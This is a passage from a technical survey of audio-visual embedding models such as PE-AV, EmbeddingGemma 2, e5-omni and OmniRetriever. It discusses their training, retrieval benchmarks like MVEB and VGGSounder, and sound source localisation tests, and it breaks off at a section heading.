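The separate scores show that direct training on a pair matters a great deal, but they offer little evidence that training on one pair improves another. The one-pair model had no training on video, so its R@1 for finding videos in MSR-VTT was 0.1%, and its accuracy on VGGSound, tested with the fused embedding, was 0.5%. Those scores rose to 33.9% and 45.5% once training covered the encoders involved. The one-pair model had already trained on the combination relevant to AudioCaps, where the score for finding sounds from text rose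 only from 31.9% to 32.9%. Accuracy at identifying a spoken language fell from 52.5% to 47.5%.

The source of the captions had a clearer effect. With the same number of training samples, a model trained only on real captions scored 16.4% on AudioCaps, one trained only on generated captions scored 26.1%, and one trained on a mix of one real caption to ten generated ones scored 32.5%. Increasing the data from about 2 million to 64 million clips raised the AudioCaps score from 27.0% to 33.6%.

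#### Results

The table compares the largest PE-AV model with the best earlier model on each test. The last column shows results for a version whose second training stage excluded the tests' own training data, so it is a fairer measure of how well the model handles new material.

| Test | Best earlier model | PE-AV | PE-AV, no data from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, text to sound (R@1) | 35.4 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
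| Clotho, text to sound (R@1) | 17.8 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| AudioCaps, video to sound (R@1) | 51.3 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| VGGSound, video to sound (R@1) | 10.8 | 48.3 | 36.5 |
| VGGSound, class from sound (accuracy) | 36.0 | 47.1 | 43.9 |
| ESC-50, class from sound (accuracy) | 95.1 | 96.0 | 94.7 |
| VCTK, speech to transcript (R@1) | 0.4 | 85.6 | 50.7 |

Vyas and colleagues adjusted every model's retrieval scores by reweighting each match using the other queries in the test. The rows can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but not with figures in other papers.

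PE-AV made its biggest gains in connecting video and sound, which it trained on directly and at scale. It also improved on earlier models with video alone, raising R@1 for finding ActivityNet videos by text from 60.4% to 66.5% and accuracy on Kinetics-400, an action recognition test, from 76.9% to 78.9%.

In an internal test of matching videos with music, a version of the model that took 16 frames from each video had an R@1 of 23.9%, while the version that took all 30 frames per second reached 46.5%. The clips ranged from 5 to 30 seconds, and the researchers observe that models with a fixed number of frames do worse when lengths vary. But a video and its soundtrack are equally long, so a model that receives every frame might match them partly by length rather than by content.

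Queries that combine modalities did better still. On AudioCaps, video together with a caption found the right sound 95.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the better of the two alone. On VGGSound, accuracy was 47.1% from sound, 48.0% from video and 51.8% from the fused embedding. Each VGGSound clip has only one label, though, so a second source of evidence about that label can raise accuracy even if the embedding doesn't capture how sound and picture are related.

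In one speech example, the recording was about a wooden fence replaced by a concrete wall. The correct transcript scored 0.40, nonsense sentences that sounded similar scored between 0.17 and 0.27, and sentences with a similar meaning but different words scored between −0.23 and −0.48. For this recording, at least, the score depended more on pronunciation than on meaning. PE-A-Frame, a variant of PE-AV, keeps a separate embedding for each moment of sound so that it can locate events in time.

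### Turning a language model into an encoder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. A multimodal language model also uses encoders to turn pieces of images and sound into vectors of the same size, which it inserts into the sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from others. By the last layer, the vector for a moment of barking can contain information from a particular part of the frame shown at that moment.

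PE-AV reduces each video frame to one vector before combining it with sound. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 140 vectors per frame. Its main attraction for grounding is that it could therefore connect a bark with the animal on the left of the frame before compressing the picture.

To produce an embedding, developers remove the part of the model that predicts the next word and reduce the final sequence of vectors to one, a step called pooling. Two methods are common. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token receives information only from earlier ones. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole input, so last-token pooling uses that vector as the embedding. Developers can instead let information flow in both directions and average all the vectors, which is called mean pooling.

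An average can still carry information about order. Suppose a bark has the vector (1, 0) and a meow has (0, 1). If nothing else affects them, their average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever comes first. But if attention has changed the second vector to reflect what came before it, the averages can differ. EBind encodes its eight frames separately before averaging them, so their order is always lost.

Brief events can still get diluted in the average. EmbeddingGemma 2 represents each second of sound with 25 vectors. A 32-second video with sound at one frame per second can have 4,480 vectors for the pictures and 800 for the sound, so a one-second bark contributes less than half a percent of the average. Attention can spread information about the bark to other vectors, but only if training rewards it. When Schechter Vera and colleagues doubled the maximum number of vectors per frame from 280 to 560, scores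 on images and documents held steady or rose, but the video score fell from 48.5 to 46.5. They suggest that the longer sequences probably diluted both the attention and the average.

These models also pool each input into a single vector before comparing it with another. A video and its soundtrack can interact inside the model if they form one input, but a text query and a video remain separate inputs, and the model still matches them using one cosine similarity. The same is true when the query is a recording and the candidate is a photograph.

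### What these models learn from

The models in this group differ mostly in their training data. In *Omni-Embed-Nemotron*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a language model that accepts text, images, sound and video. They froze its audio and vision encoders and trained only small additions to the language model, on text-text and text-image pairs. The adapted model could still search sound and video because Qwen2.5-Omni had already learned to interpret them. This resembles emergent alignment in ImageBind, except that the connection between sound, vision and text comes from Qwen2.5-Omni's earlier training to generate text.

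*Ovis-Embedding* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, starts from the same Qwen model but trains it on a much broader collection, provisionally put at about 50 million pairs. The pairs match text with text, images, video and sound, and some inputs combine several modalities. Training begins with small additions to the model's weights, because changing all the weights at once damaged what it had already learned. In the next stage, all the weights change, and each small batch comes from a single dataset, such as captions of everyday sounds, so the model has to use the candidates' content to tell them apart. In a mixed batch, it can often rule out wrong candidates by their modality, length or style.

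For some of its text data, *Ovis-Embedding* takes a document that satisfies several conditions and rewrites it to violate exactly one. The altered documents are hard negatives in the strict sense, and the paper points out that a model which compresses a document into one vector must place the altered version extremely close to the original. For sound, the wrong candidates come from the same kind of task where possible, but the paper describes no such minimal changes. For video retrieval, they are random videos that belong to other queries. The training that most directly rewards attention to a single relation or attribute therefore uses text, and its benefits may or may not carry over to scenes.

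In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Google's general embedding model of the same name. They first trained it on text, code and images, and added documents, sound and video in the final stage. The model uses two-way attention, mean pooling and embeddings of 3,072 numbers. Google Cloud's developer page, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2*, lists an option to extract a video's soundtrack and place it between the frames. The paper's main test of sound uses spoken questions to search text. Embedding the speech directly scored 74.0, compared with 70.4 for transcribing it first, so the model handles speech well. But the test doesn't cover sounds such as barking or how they relate to a picture.

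EmbeddingGemma 2, from October 2026, is much smaller than Gemini Embedding 2, with 744 million parameters and embeddings of 768 numbers. It can take a video as alternating frames and one-second audio clips, with a text timestamp before each. It was trained first to copy Gemini Embedding 2's embeddings and then with contrastive learning on pairs. In a test of an intermediate version, the contrastive stage raised the video score from 43.3 to 47.8, while more copying with about the same amount of computation raised it only to 43.9. ImageBind's earlier experiment with depth maps had a similar result.

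Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) returned to text as an anchor in *Omni-Embed-Mini*. Adding modalities to a text embedding model usually makes it worse at text, so they froze the whole text model. They used automatic captioners to help write a long caption for each recording, image or video, embedded the caption with the frozen model, and trained new encoders to map the recording, image or video to the same point. Replacing the original captions with long, detailed ones raised the average score from 23.8 to 30.8, and the video score from 4.7 to 18.8.

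A detailed caption can include details that a label omits. One example describes a speaker's voice, pace and accent, quotes the words spoken, and notes the lack of background noise, which the frozen image vectors in ImageBind could hardly convey. But the target is useful for learning a relation only if the caption states that relation and the frozen text model represents it properly. The 0.9-billion-parameter version also scored well below larger models overall, at 36.3, while most of the other models tested scored between 47 and 53.

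### Three alignment problems and their fixes

Most of these models get their alignment from a language model and adjust it with contrastive training. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *e5-omni* that this approach leaves three problems when a batch mixes modalities, and propose a fix for each.

The first problem is that a single temperature doesn't suit every modality. Sounds and videos tend to be noisier than text, so the same difference in similarity is less reliable evidence of a match. e5-omni learns one temperature for each modality and averages the temperatures of the two inputs being compared. The learned temperatures are 0.0130 for text, 0.0127 for images, 0.0219 for audio and 0.0223 for video. A candidate with a cosine similarity 0.05 higher than another's therefore gets 49 times the weight when text is compared with images, but 18 times when text is compared with sound.

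Most wrong candidates soon become too easy. Once a model can tell a barking dog from a scanned invoice, it learns almost nothing from comparing them. e5-omni therefore discards the easiest 10% of wrong candidates at first and gradually raises the share to 50%. But some of the hardest "wrong" candidates can be right, such as another recording of a barking dog. To reduce the harm, the loss subtracts a tenth of the true pair's term from the total for the wrong candidates.

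Embeddings of different modalities can have different averages and spreads, which makes rankings unstable. Chen and colleagues whiten the embeddings in each batch, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread. They also penalize any remaining difference between the covariance of the queries and that of the targets. Covariance measures how the dimensions vary together.

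Removing any one of these fixes lowered R@1 on AudioCaps from 37.7% to between 36.3% and 37.0%. All three together raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMEB-V2, a collection of 78 tasks with images, video and documents, from 64.4 to 66.4. These improvements are modest, and the version without the fixes was already far ahead of Omni-Embed-Nemotron, which scored 51.5. Most of e5-omni's lead must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely its training data. e5-omni had trained on data from both benchmarks, while Omni-Embed-Nemotron had not trained on sound at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to improve compositional understanding.

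### Does a better language model make a better embedding model?

Xiao, Chan and colleagues, who developed LCO-Embedding in 2025, argue that a model that generates text about images and sound has already learned to align them, and that contrastive training only refines that alignment. If so, models that are better at generating answers should make better embedding models.

Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The same training method scored 60.5 on MMEB-V2 with a 2-billion-parameter language model, 62.9 and 63.1 with two 3-billion-parameter models, and 65.4 and 66.4 with two 7-billion-parameter models. But the models differ in both size and ability to generate answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each affects the scores.

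Embedding models built from the same starting model can perform very differently. Omni-Embed-Nemotron and the Ovis model both come from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but *Ovis-Embedding* reports scores of 36.5 for Omni-Embed-Nemotron and 50.1 for the Ovis model on the sound tasks of MMEB-v3, a larger successor to MMEB-V2. LCO-Embedding, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.2. A capable language model may raise the best performance an embedding model can reach, but how close the embedding model gets to it depends heavily on further training.

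### Does processing sound and picture together help?

The ability to process sound and picture together is what most distinguishes these models from ImageBind, but the most direct test gave a surprising result. Xu and colleagues searched 10,000 videos using questions about them, and compared several ways of representing the videos:

| Input from the video | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Frames only | 0.449 |
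| Sound only | 0.541 |
| Frames and sound interleaved in one sequence | 0.470 |
| Frames and sound encoded separately, scores combined | 0.566 |
| Transcript of the speech only | 0.608 |

Interleaving the two streams was worse than using sound alone. On a set of recorded lectures, interleaving beat sound alone, 0.837 to 0.824, but separate encoding was again better, at 0.847. Xu and colleagues chose separate encoding for their model and suggest that keeping each stream whole helps retrieval.

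This result doesn't show that joint processing is useless. The model's embedding training included no sound or video, so it had not learned to preserve connections between the two when pooling them. The questions also seem to depend mainly on what people say, since the transcript alone did best. Asking which of two animals barked would be a better test. Still, the result shows that letting a model relate sound to picture can make its embedding worse.

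The models compare as follows:

| Model | Route | Training pairs | Where sound and picture interact | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Text as anchor | Each modality with text | Only in the final similarity | One vector per input |
| C-MCR | Joined spaces | The same text in two models | Only in the final similarity | One vector per input |
| EBind | Joined spaces | Audio with text, images and video | Only in the final similarity | One vector of 1,024 numbers |
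| PE-AV | Many direct pairs | Ten combinations of audio, video and captions | In a fusion encoder, after each frame has become one vector | Separate audio, video and fused vectors of 1,024 numbers |
| Omni-Embed-Nemotron | Adapted language model | Text with text and images | Only when the two streams' scores are combined | A separate score for each stream |
| e5-omni | Adapted language model | Text with text, images, video, audio and documents | In the language model, if one input contains both | One vector per input |
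| Ovis-Embedding | Adapted language model | Text with all modalities, and mixed inputs | In the language model | One vector of 2,048 numbers |
| Omni-Embed-Mini | Frozen text model as anchor | Each item with a detailed caption | In the frozen text model, if one input contains both | One vector per input |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Adapted language model | Text, code and images, then also documents, audio and video | In the language model | One vector of up to 3,072 numbers |
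| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Adapted language model | Gemini Embedding 2's vectors, then pairs in all modalities | In the language model | One vector of up to 768 numbers |

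## What do retrieval and classification scores show?

Most of the scores given so far come from five datasets: ESC-50, VGGSound, AudioCaps, Clotho and MSR-VTT. A model can do well on all of them by recognising which things a clip contains. Newer collections of tests cover far more data, but nearly all their tasks have the same weakness.

### What the standard tests require

ESC-50 is the easiest of these benchmarks, since the model only has to place each recording closer to the right label than to the other 49. Scores have reached 96%, which leaves little room to separate good models. VGGSound has many more classes, some very similar, such as a running electric fan and air conditioning noise, but the model still needs only one label for each ten-second clip.

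The other three datasets test retrieval, usually with a caption as the query. *OmniRetriever* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard pools as 975 recordings for AudioCaps, 1,045 for Clotho and 1,000 videos for MSR-VTT. A caption may describe a relation, such as one sound following another, but the wrong candidates are the other clips in the pool, and most of those contain different things from the correct one.

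A made-up collection of 1,000 clips shows how much this matters. The query is "a man talks, then a dog barks in the rain". Suppose that 3% of the clips contain barking, 3% contain rain and 20% contain a man's voice, and that these occur independently. Take a model that recognises sounds perfectly but knows nothing about their order, and that picks at random among the clips containing everything it recognised in the query. If p is the probability that any other clip contains all of those sounds too, the model ranks the right clip first with probability

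[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰] / (1000p)

| Sounds the model recognises | p | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Barking | 0.03 | 3% |
| Barking and rain | 0.0009 | 66% |
| Barking, rain and a man's voice | 0.00018 | 92% |

With three sounds, the model reaches 92% without using the word "then", so perfect knowledge of order could add at most eight percentage points. Adding a single clip with the same three sounds in a different order would lower the model's chance of a correct answer to 47%, which is why stricter tests include such clips, known as hard negatives.

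Real models recognise sounds less reliably, and real captions are vaguer. On Clotho, the best models rank the right recording first only about a quarter of the time. They may be missing relations between sounds or confusing one kind of rustling with another, and we can't tell which from R@1.

### The broad suites of 2026

MAEB, described earlier, compares models of sound. MMEB-v3 covers images, video, documents and sound, and its 11 audio tasks include classification, retrieval and finding when something happens. El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026) built *MVEB*, the widest suite for video with its soundtrack. They chose 23 of its 184 tasks for the main benchmark, partly by removing tasks that ranked models in nearly the same order as another task.

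El Assadi and colleagues tested 33 models, 16 of which could do all 23 tasks. LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B, an adapted language model, came first overall. EBind, which is much smaller, had the best retrieval average, with an nDCG@10 of 62.3 against 58.7 for LCO. However, when they compared each model's declared training data with the benchmark, they found that EBind had trained on datasets used in four of the ten retrieval tasks. On the other six, LCO averaged 63.8 and EBind 60.0.

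EBind's video embedding ignores the order of the frames, yet its lower score is still within four points of LCO's. These tasks therefore probably don't depend heavily on the order of visual events.

On seven tasks with longer videos, giving models eight frames instead of one raised the average score by 43.7%. The gain could come from the order of the frames, but it could also come from the additional things they show. A single frame of someone making breakfast might show only a bowl, while eight might also show eggs and a pan.

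The full pool of 184 tasks includes Vinoground, a set of short videos designed to test reasoning about time. Every model scored between about 50 and 55 on it, including those never trained for retrieval. El Assadi and colleagues left Vinoground out of the 23 main tasks, so these poor results don't affect the main ranking.

MVEB's question-answering tasks also come closer to testing relations. The model receives a video and a question, and its answer is the option whose embedding is most similar. LCO answered 85.7% of the questions in AVQA correctly (guessing would give 25%). On AV-SpeakerBench, which asks about people speaking in videos, it scored only 33.8% with sound and 34.3% without. But on Daily-Omni, which asks about the timing of sound and picture, adding sound raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9%.

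A low score doesn't always mean a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B can answer questions about videos in text, but it averaged 12.8 on MVEB when El Assadi and colleagues pooled its internal vectors into an embedding. e5-omni-7B, which is the same model after contrastive training, averaged 55.0. The benchmark measures what is available through cosine similarity, so knowledge that a model can use only when generating text doesn't raise its score.

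#### Twelve directions of search

Most retrieval datasets test only text with video, or text with sound. Liu and colleagues at Memories.ai built OmniRetriever-Bench from 3,782 clips, each with a caption, video and soundtrack. Gemini 3.0 Pro drafted the captions, and trained annotators checked them against the picture and sound. Any one of the three inputs, or a pair of them, can be the query or the target, which gives 12 directions. Every search covers all 3,782 clips, so random guessing would give an R@1 of 0.03%.

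The table gives R@1 in percent for Gemini Embedding 2 and for Liu and colleagues' own model, OmniRetriever-7B. Each cell has the score for the direction shown, then the score for the reverse direction.

| Query → target | Gemini Embedding 2 | OmniRetriever-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text → video | 55.1 / 53.8 | 48.9 / 46.3 |
| Text → sound | 12.6 / 1.5 | 14.2 / 11.9 |
| Video → sound | 13.8 / 15.8 | 25.5 / 25.0 |
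| Text → sound and video | 55.5 / 50.2 | 45.4 / 44.5 |
| Sound → text and video | 6.0 / 16.8 | 23.5 / 26.1 |
| Video → sound and text | 55.0 / 61.5 | 52.5 / 54.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 33.1 | 34.8 |

OmniRetriever-7B is an adapted language model. During training, it embeds each clip's text, video and sound separately, then all three together. An extra loss pulls the separate vectors towards the joint one. Ordinary contrastive training on pairs raised the starting model's average score from 25.3 to 31.1, and adding the extra loss raised it to 34.6. Another loss, which uses triples with one input taken from a different clip, added 0.2.

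The model's lead over Gemini Embedding 2 is small, and the same company built the model and the test. No test clip appears in the training data, but the test and the training data both include the company's own videos, which may give its model an advantage. The scores for each retrieval direction are more informative than the average because they show that both models connect text with video far better than text with sound. Gemini Embedding 2 finds the right caption for a recording only 1.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Google's service doesn't process sound in a way that suits retrieval, so this result may reflect the service rather than the limits of the model.

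Searching with two inputs can give a model more clues about which clip to find, but it doesn't necessarily test whether the model relates the inputs to each other. Given a caption about a dog and the sound of rain, a model could find a video of a dog in the rain even if it treated "dog" and "rain" separately.

#### The leading scores

These are the best scores in the comparisons discussed so far, with the date of each comparison:

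| Test | Leading model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | PE-AV | 96.0% accuracy | 2025 |
| VGGSound, from sound and video | EBind | 52.3% accuracy | June 2026 |
| AudioCaps, text to sound | PE-AV | 45.8% R@1 | 2025 |
| Clotho, text to sound | PE-AV | 23.7% R@1 | 2025 |
| MSR-VTT, text to video | Gemini Embedding 2 | 53.9% R@1 | May 2026 |
| MAEB, sound and text retrieval | An adapted language model | 50.3% average | 2026 |
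| MMEB-v3, sound tasks | Ovis-Embedding | 50.1 average | 2026 |
| MVEB, all 23 tasks | LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | 57.6 average | June 2026 |
| MVEB, retrieval | EBind | 62.3 nDCG@10 | June 2026 |
| OmniRetriever-Bench | OmniRetriever-7B | 34.8% average R@1 | May 2026 |

The rows use different metrics and candidate sets. Even tests on the same dataset can differ. The AudioCaps pool has 975 recordings in Liu and colleagues' list, 796 in ImageBind's test and about 665 in MVEB. A smaller pool makes it easier to rank the right recording first. The MVEB results predate EmbeddingGemma 2.

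### Why two models lead on different datasets

In one MVEB task, the model is given a silent video and its caption and has to find the soundtrack. LCO averages 53.8 over nine datasets and EBind averages 41.7, but each clearly leads on some of them. The scores below are nDCG@10, and the last column gives the results of the check on EBind's training data. That check covered only datasets in the 23 main tasks.

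| Dataset | EBind | LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | Did EBind train on this dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 86.5 | 55.9 | Yes |
| VALOR-32K | 50.3 | 30.8 | Yes |
| DiDeMo | 35.8 | 25.9 | Not checked |
| VGGSound | 63.3 | 61.8 | Yes |
| MSR-VTT | 41.7 | 48.5 | Not checked |
| VATEX | 40.2 | 48.9 | No overlap declared |
| AVMeme Exam | 34.9 | 67.1 | No overlap declared |
| YouCook2 | 5.3 | 51.8 | No overlap declared |
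| Shot2Story20K | 17.8 | 93.1 | Not checked |

LCO's largest leads plausibly come from understanding speech. YouCook2 consists of steps from cooking videos in which the cook often explains what is happening, and Shot2Story20K comes with captions of the narration. A model that understands "now add the onions" can match the soundtrack to a picture of onions. EBind uses ImageBind's audio encoder, whose training required little understanding of spoken words.

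Other results support this explanation. LCO still leads EBind when the query is the silent video alone, by 83.1 to 20.4 on Shot2Story20K and 35.6 to 7.8 on YouCook2. The gap therefore can't be mainly due to how EBind combines a caption with a video. Omni-Embed-Nemotron also beats EBind by a wide margin when the caption is included, scoring 81.4 on Shot2Story20K and 36.0 on YouCook2. Its embedding training included no sound, so it must have learned to interpret speech earlier.

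However, training on speech isn't enough. The largest PE-AV model matches speech to its exact transcript well, but it scores only 26.4 on Shot2Story20K and 2.8 on YouCook2. It may rely too much on pronunciation, as in the fence example. A caption for a cooking step usually describes what the cook does instead of repeating the cook's words, so a model has to use the meaning of the narration to match the two.

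Speech explains EBind's leads less well. EBind trained on the datasets behind three of its four leads, and this overlap could explain much of its advantage. The check for overlap relies on developers' declarations, so it can miss cases. For example, it lists no overlap for e5-omni, although e5-omni's training included data from AudioCaps.

A more direct test would remove the speech from the soundtracks and keep the other sounds. If LCO's advantage on YouCook2 then disappeared, speech would explain that advantage. Even so, LCO would not need to know much about relations to succeed. It could find the right clip by matching the word "onions" in the narration to the onions on screen, just as it could match a bark to a dog.

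### What can be seen and what can be heard

Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined the 15,446 clips in VGGSound's test set and found that most contain more than one of the 309 classes but have only one label. A model that predicts "playing acoustic guitar" for a clip of a band is marked wrong if the label is "playing drum kit". They also found two pairs of synonymous classes, including "dog barking" and "dog bow-wow", so a model that recognises a bark perfectly can still be marked wrong for choosing the other label.

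They also found that 48.43% of the clips had misaligned sound and picture, for example because the labelled thing was audible but out of view. Lee and colleagues' reviewers had found far fewer mismatches in VGGSound, but the two groups probably applied different standards. A clip of a violinist with birdsong in the background may seem well matched overall, but if it is labelled "birdsong", nothing on screen matches the label.

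Zverev and colleagues relabelled the whole test set and called the result VGGSounder. Four experts first labelled 417 clips as a reference. The researchers then used several models and hand-written rules to propose about 30 possible classes per clip. These proposals included 93% of the experts' labels. Paid annotators marked whether each proposed class was audible, visible or both, and could add missing classes. Each batch of 20 clips included two from the reference set, and the researchers rejected batches with poor answers on those two. More than a quarter of the final labels are for classes that are audible but not visible, and very few are for classes that are visible but not audible.

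Researchers can use these marks to check which input a model uses. Zverev and colleagues tested 11 models on the sound alone, the picture alone and both together. They measured how often a model that was right with one input became wrong with both, which they call modality confusion. The models did poorly overall, and the researchers concluded that the Gemini models they tested relied entirely on the picture. A model that uses only the picture can still score well on the original VGGSound when the labelled thing is visible.

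VGGSounder doesn't test whether a model connects sounds with their visible sources. If a video shows two dogs and one barks, "dog barking" is both audible and visible, but the label doesn't specify which dog barked. A model could get a perfect score by detecting barking in the soundtrack and dogs in the picture, without linking the two.

El Assadi and colleagues ran many MVEB tasks with and without the soundtrack. Across 14 models, adding sound raised scores by an average of 1.6 points on datasets whose annotators had used both sound and picture, and lowered them by an average of 4.6 points on datasets whose annotators had used only the picture. Among the datasets annotated with both, results ranged from a gain of 15.1 points for retrieval on AudioCaps to a loss of 3.5 on VGGSound.

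MSR-VTT is one of the datasets with labels based only on the picture, and adding sound lowered scores on those datasets by 3.0 points on average. This helps to explain why sound improved ImageBind's results so little on MSR-VTT. If a caption describes only what someone saw, background music moves the clip's embedding towards content that the caption doesn't mention. That shift can lower the score even though it may make the embedding a more complete description of the clip.

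### The case for these tests

Many people who search a sound library for a dog barking in the rain will accept any clip with both sounds and don't care whether the barking or the rain starts first. Most other clips in the library contain different sounds, as in the standard tests. A score based largely on coarse matching is therefore a fair measure of how well this kind of search will work, and a test of only nearly identical clips would be less representative.

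The broad suites can also expose failures that a developer might otherwise miss. Gemini Embedding 2, for example, has excellent text-to-video results but is worse at finding captions for recordings. The difference between LCO and EBind on narrated videos is also useful to anyone building a search system for lectures or cooking lessons.

A model can't tie a bark to the dog on the left if it doesn't recognise the bark. Coarse matching also narrows the choice for methods that examine relations. On AudioCaps, the CLAP model from Wu and colleagues placed the right recording in the top ten more than twice as often as in first place. A slower model could then compare the caption with those ten recordings in full, including the order of the sounds, without processing the whole collection.

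## Can the models tell where and when a sound occurs?

A model can find the right clip for "a dog barking" without locating the dog in the picture or the bark in the soundtrack, so researchers test these abilities with other tasks. In sound source localisation, the model receives an image and a recording and must mark the part of the image the sound comes from. In audio-visual segmentation, it must outline the sounding object exactly in each frame of a video. In sound event detection, it must identify when each sound starts and stops.

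### From patches to a heat map

ImageBind's image encoder computes a vector for every patch of a picture, plus a summary vector that becomes the embedding. Localisation uses the patch vectors. *Induction Network* (2023) describes a typical calculation, in which the model computes the cosine similarity between the vector for the whole recording and the vector for each patch. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The result is a heat map, and a threshold turns it into a marked region.

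Some made-up numbers show a weakness of the rescaling:

| | Dog | Cat | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a bark | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| After rescaling | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Similarity to silence | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| After rescaling | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The dog is the hottest spot in both maps, although nothing in the picture matches the silence.

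ImageBind's training gives its patch vectors no direct reason to line up with sounds, because the loss compares only the summary vectors. Hamilton, Zisserman and colleagues (2024), in *Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"*, found that several models with excellent retrieval scores could not link sounds to objects through their patch vectors. Their own model, DenseAV, builds the patches into the similarity score used in training. In simplified form, with aₜ as the audio vector for moment t, v(i, j) as the vector for the patch in row i and column j, and T moments in all, the score is

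S = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢⱼ aₜ · v(i, j)

For each moment, the formula takes the product of the sound with the patch that matches it best, and then it averages these products over the moments. Suppose a bark has a product of 0.8 with the dog patch and 0.2 with the cat patch, and a meow has products of 0.1 and 0.7 with the same patches. A recording of the bark and then the meow scores (0.8 + 0.7)/2, or 0.75, with a picture of both animals, and (0.8 + 0.1)/2, or 0.45, with a picture of the dog alone. The loss therefore rewards patches that match particular sounds.

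The full model also computes two sets of these products, called heads, and takes the higher value. After training on natural sounds and spoken descriptions, one head linked sounds with the objects that make them, and the other linked spoken words with the objects they name.

DenseAV can produce a separate heat map for every moment of sound, but its final score discards most of that detail. If the dog and the cat swapped places in the image but kept the same patch vectors, the score would still be 0.75.

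### How the tests score a location

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the marked region and the correct one, divided by the number in either. Localisation papers use a version called consensus IoU (cIoU), in which the correct region comes from several annotators. The cIoU score in a results table is usually the percentage of images with a cIoU of at least 0.5.

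| Dataset | Material | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-SS | About 5,000 videos from VGGSound, in 221 classes | The region of the sounding object |
| IS3 | 3,242 synthetic images, each with two objects and a sound for each | The region of the object that matches the sound |
| AVSBench-Object | Videos with sound | An outline of whatever is sounding |
| AVSBench-Semantic | Videos with sound | The outline and the object's class |

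*Localizing Visual Sounds the Hard Way* (2021) introduced VGG-SS and LVS, a model that uses parts of the same image as hard negatives. For a picture of a barking dog in a yard, the training loss pushes the embedding of the bark away from the embeddings of the grass and of other pictures.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. A common rule is to mark the hottest 50% of the pixels. If the object covers 10% of the image, even a perfect heat map has an IoU of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Other researchers mark exactly as many pixels as the object covers. That rule is fairer to small objects, but Juanola, Haro and Fuentes (2024) argue in *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio* that it reveals how large the object is and that it is visible.

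The regions that benchmarks mark as correct also have faults. The CLIP-based localiser in *Hearing and Seeing Through CLIP* (2025) beat other self-supervised methods by a wide margin on VGG-SS but fell behind on an older dataset, SoundNet-Flickr. The paper attributes this to the older dataset's coarse boxes, which favour models that mark coarse regions.

### When the obvious object is the right answer

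Most localisation tests use images with one sounding object in plain view. A video of someone playing the piano usually shows one large piano, so a model that marks the most prominent object can succeed without using the sound.

Juanola and colleagues tested for this by pairing the images in VGG-SS and IS3 with silence, random noise, and sounds from a different category, such as an engine with a picture of an animal. The correct heat map in each case is empty. They then chose one fixed threshold for each model, high enough to leave the VGG-SS map empty for at least three quarters of each type of mismatched audio. The table gives cIoU scores for the images' real sounds, first with the object's size known and then with the fixed threshold.

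| Model | VGG-SS, size known | VGG-SS, fixed threshold | IS3, size known | IS3, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCGrad | 37.1 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| LVS | 38.6 | 2.3 | 39.4 | 2.0 |
| EZ-VSL | 44.7 | 12.8 | 42.1 | 3.5 |
| SSL-TIE | 49.9 | 18.7 | 51.5 | 17.4 |
| SSL-Align | 53.1 | 16.7 | 63.1 | 22.5 |

Scores fell steeply with the fixed threshold because most models gave similar peak values to matching sounds, silence and unrelated sounds. *SOUPLE* (2026) lists a VGG-SS score of 36.0 for EZ-VSL. EZ-VSL therefore appears to locate 13%, 36% or 45% of sounds, depending on the evaluation.

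IS3 is a more direct check because each image comes with two sounds that have different correct answers. A model that ignores the sound should find only one of the two objects and so score at most about 50, though slightly more is possible when one object is much larger than the other. SSL-Align scored 63.1, which suggests that it uses the sound. But in an image of a man with a ukulele, LVS highlighted nearly the same region for the man's voice, the ukulele and silence, and RCGrad's map was the same for every sound.

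Newer work includes unrelated sounds more often. *Learning from Silence and Noise for Visual Sound Source Localization* (2025) gives an example with a picture of several chickens. SSL-TIE and the paper's own model, SSL-SaN, both find the right region when the chickens make the sound, but SSL-TIE also highlights part of the chickens when the sound comes from something out of view.

Even IS3 requires only coarse matching, applied to regions instead of whole images. A model can find the ukulele by comparing its sound with what ukuleles look like. If the picture showed two similar dogs, this method would highlight both.

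Segmentation models get more information than localisation models. They receive video, so they could use movement to identify the source of a sound, and they learn from correct outlines, while most localisation models learn only from matched images and sounds. Still, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Visual Segmentation via Depth-Guided Collaborative Modeling*, report that existing models often drift towards prominent but silent objects in complex scenes. To correct this, they estimate how far away each part of the picture is, which raised the average IoU on AVSBench-Semantic by 10.2% relative to the best earlier model.

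The gain could come from cleaner outlines as well as from better choices between objects. The model converts the soundtrack to a single channel before representing the sound for each frame with 128 numbers, so it can't use differences between the left and right channels to decide which of two dogs barked.

### What ImageBind can locate

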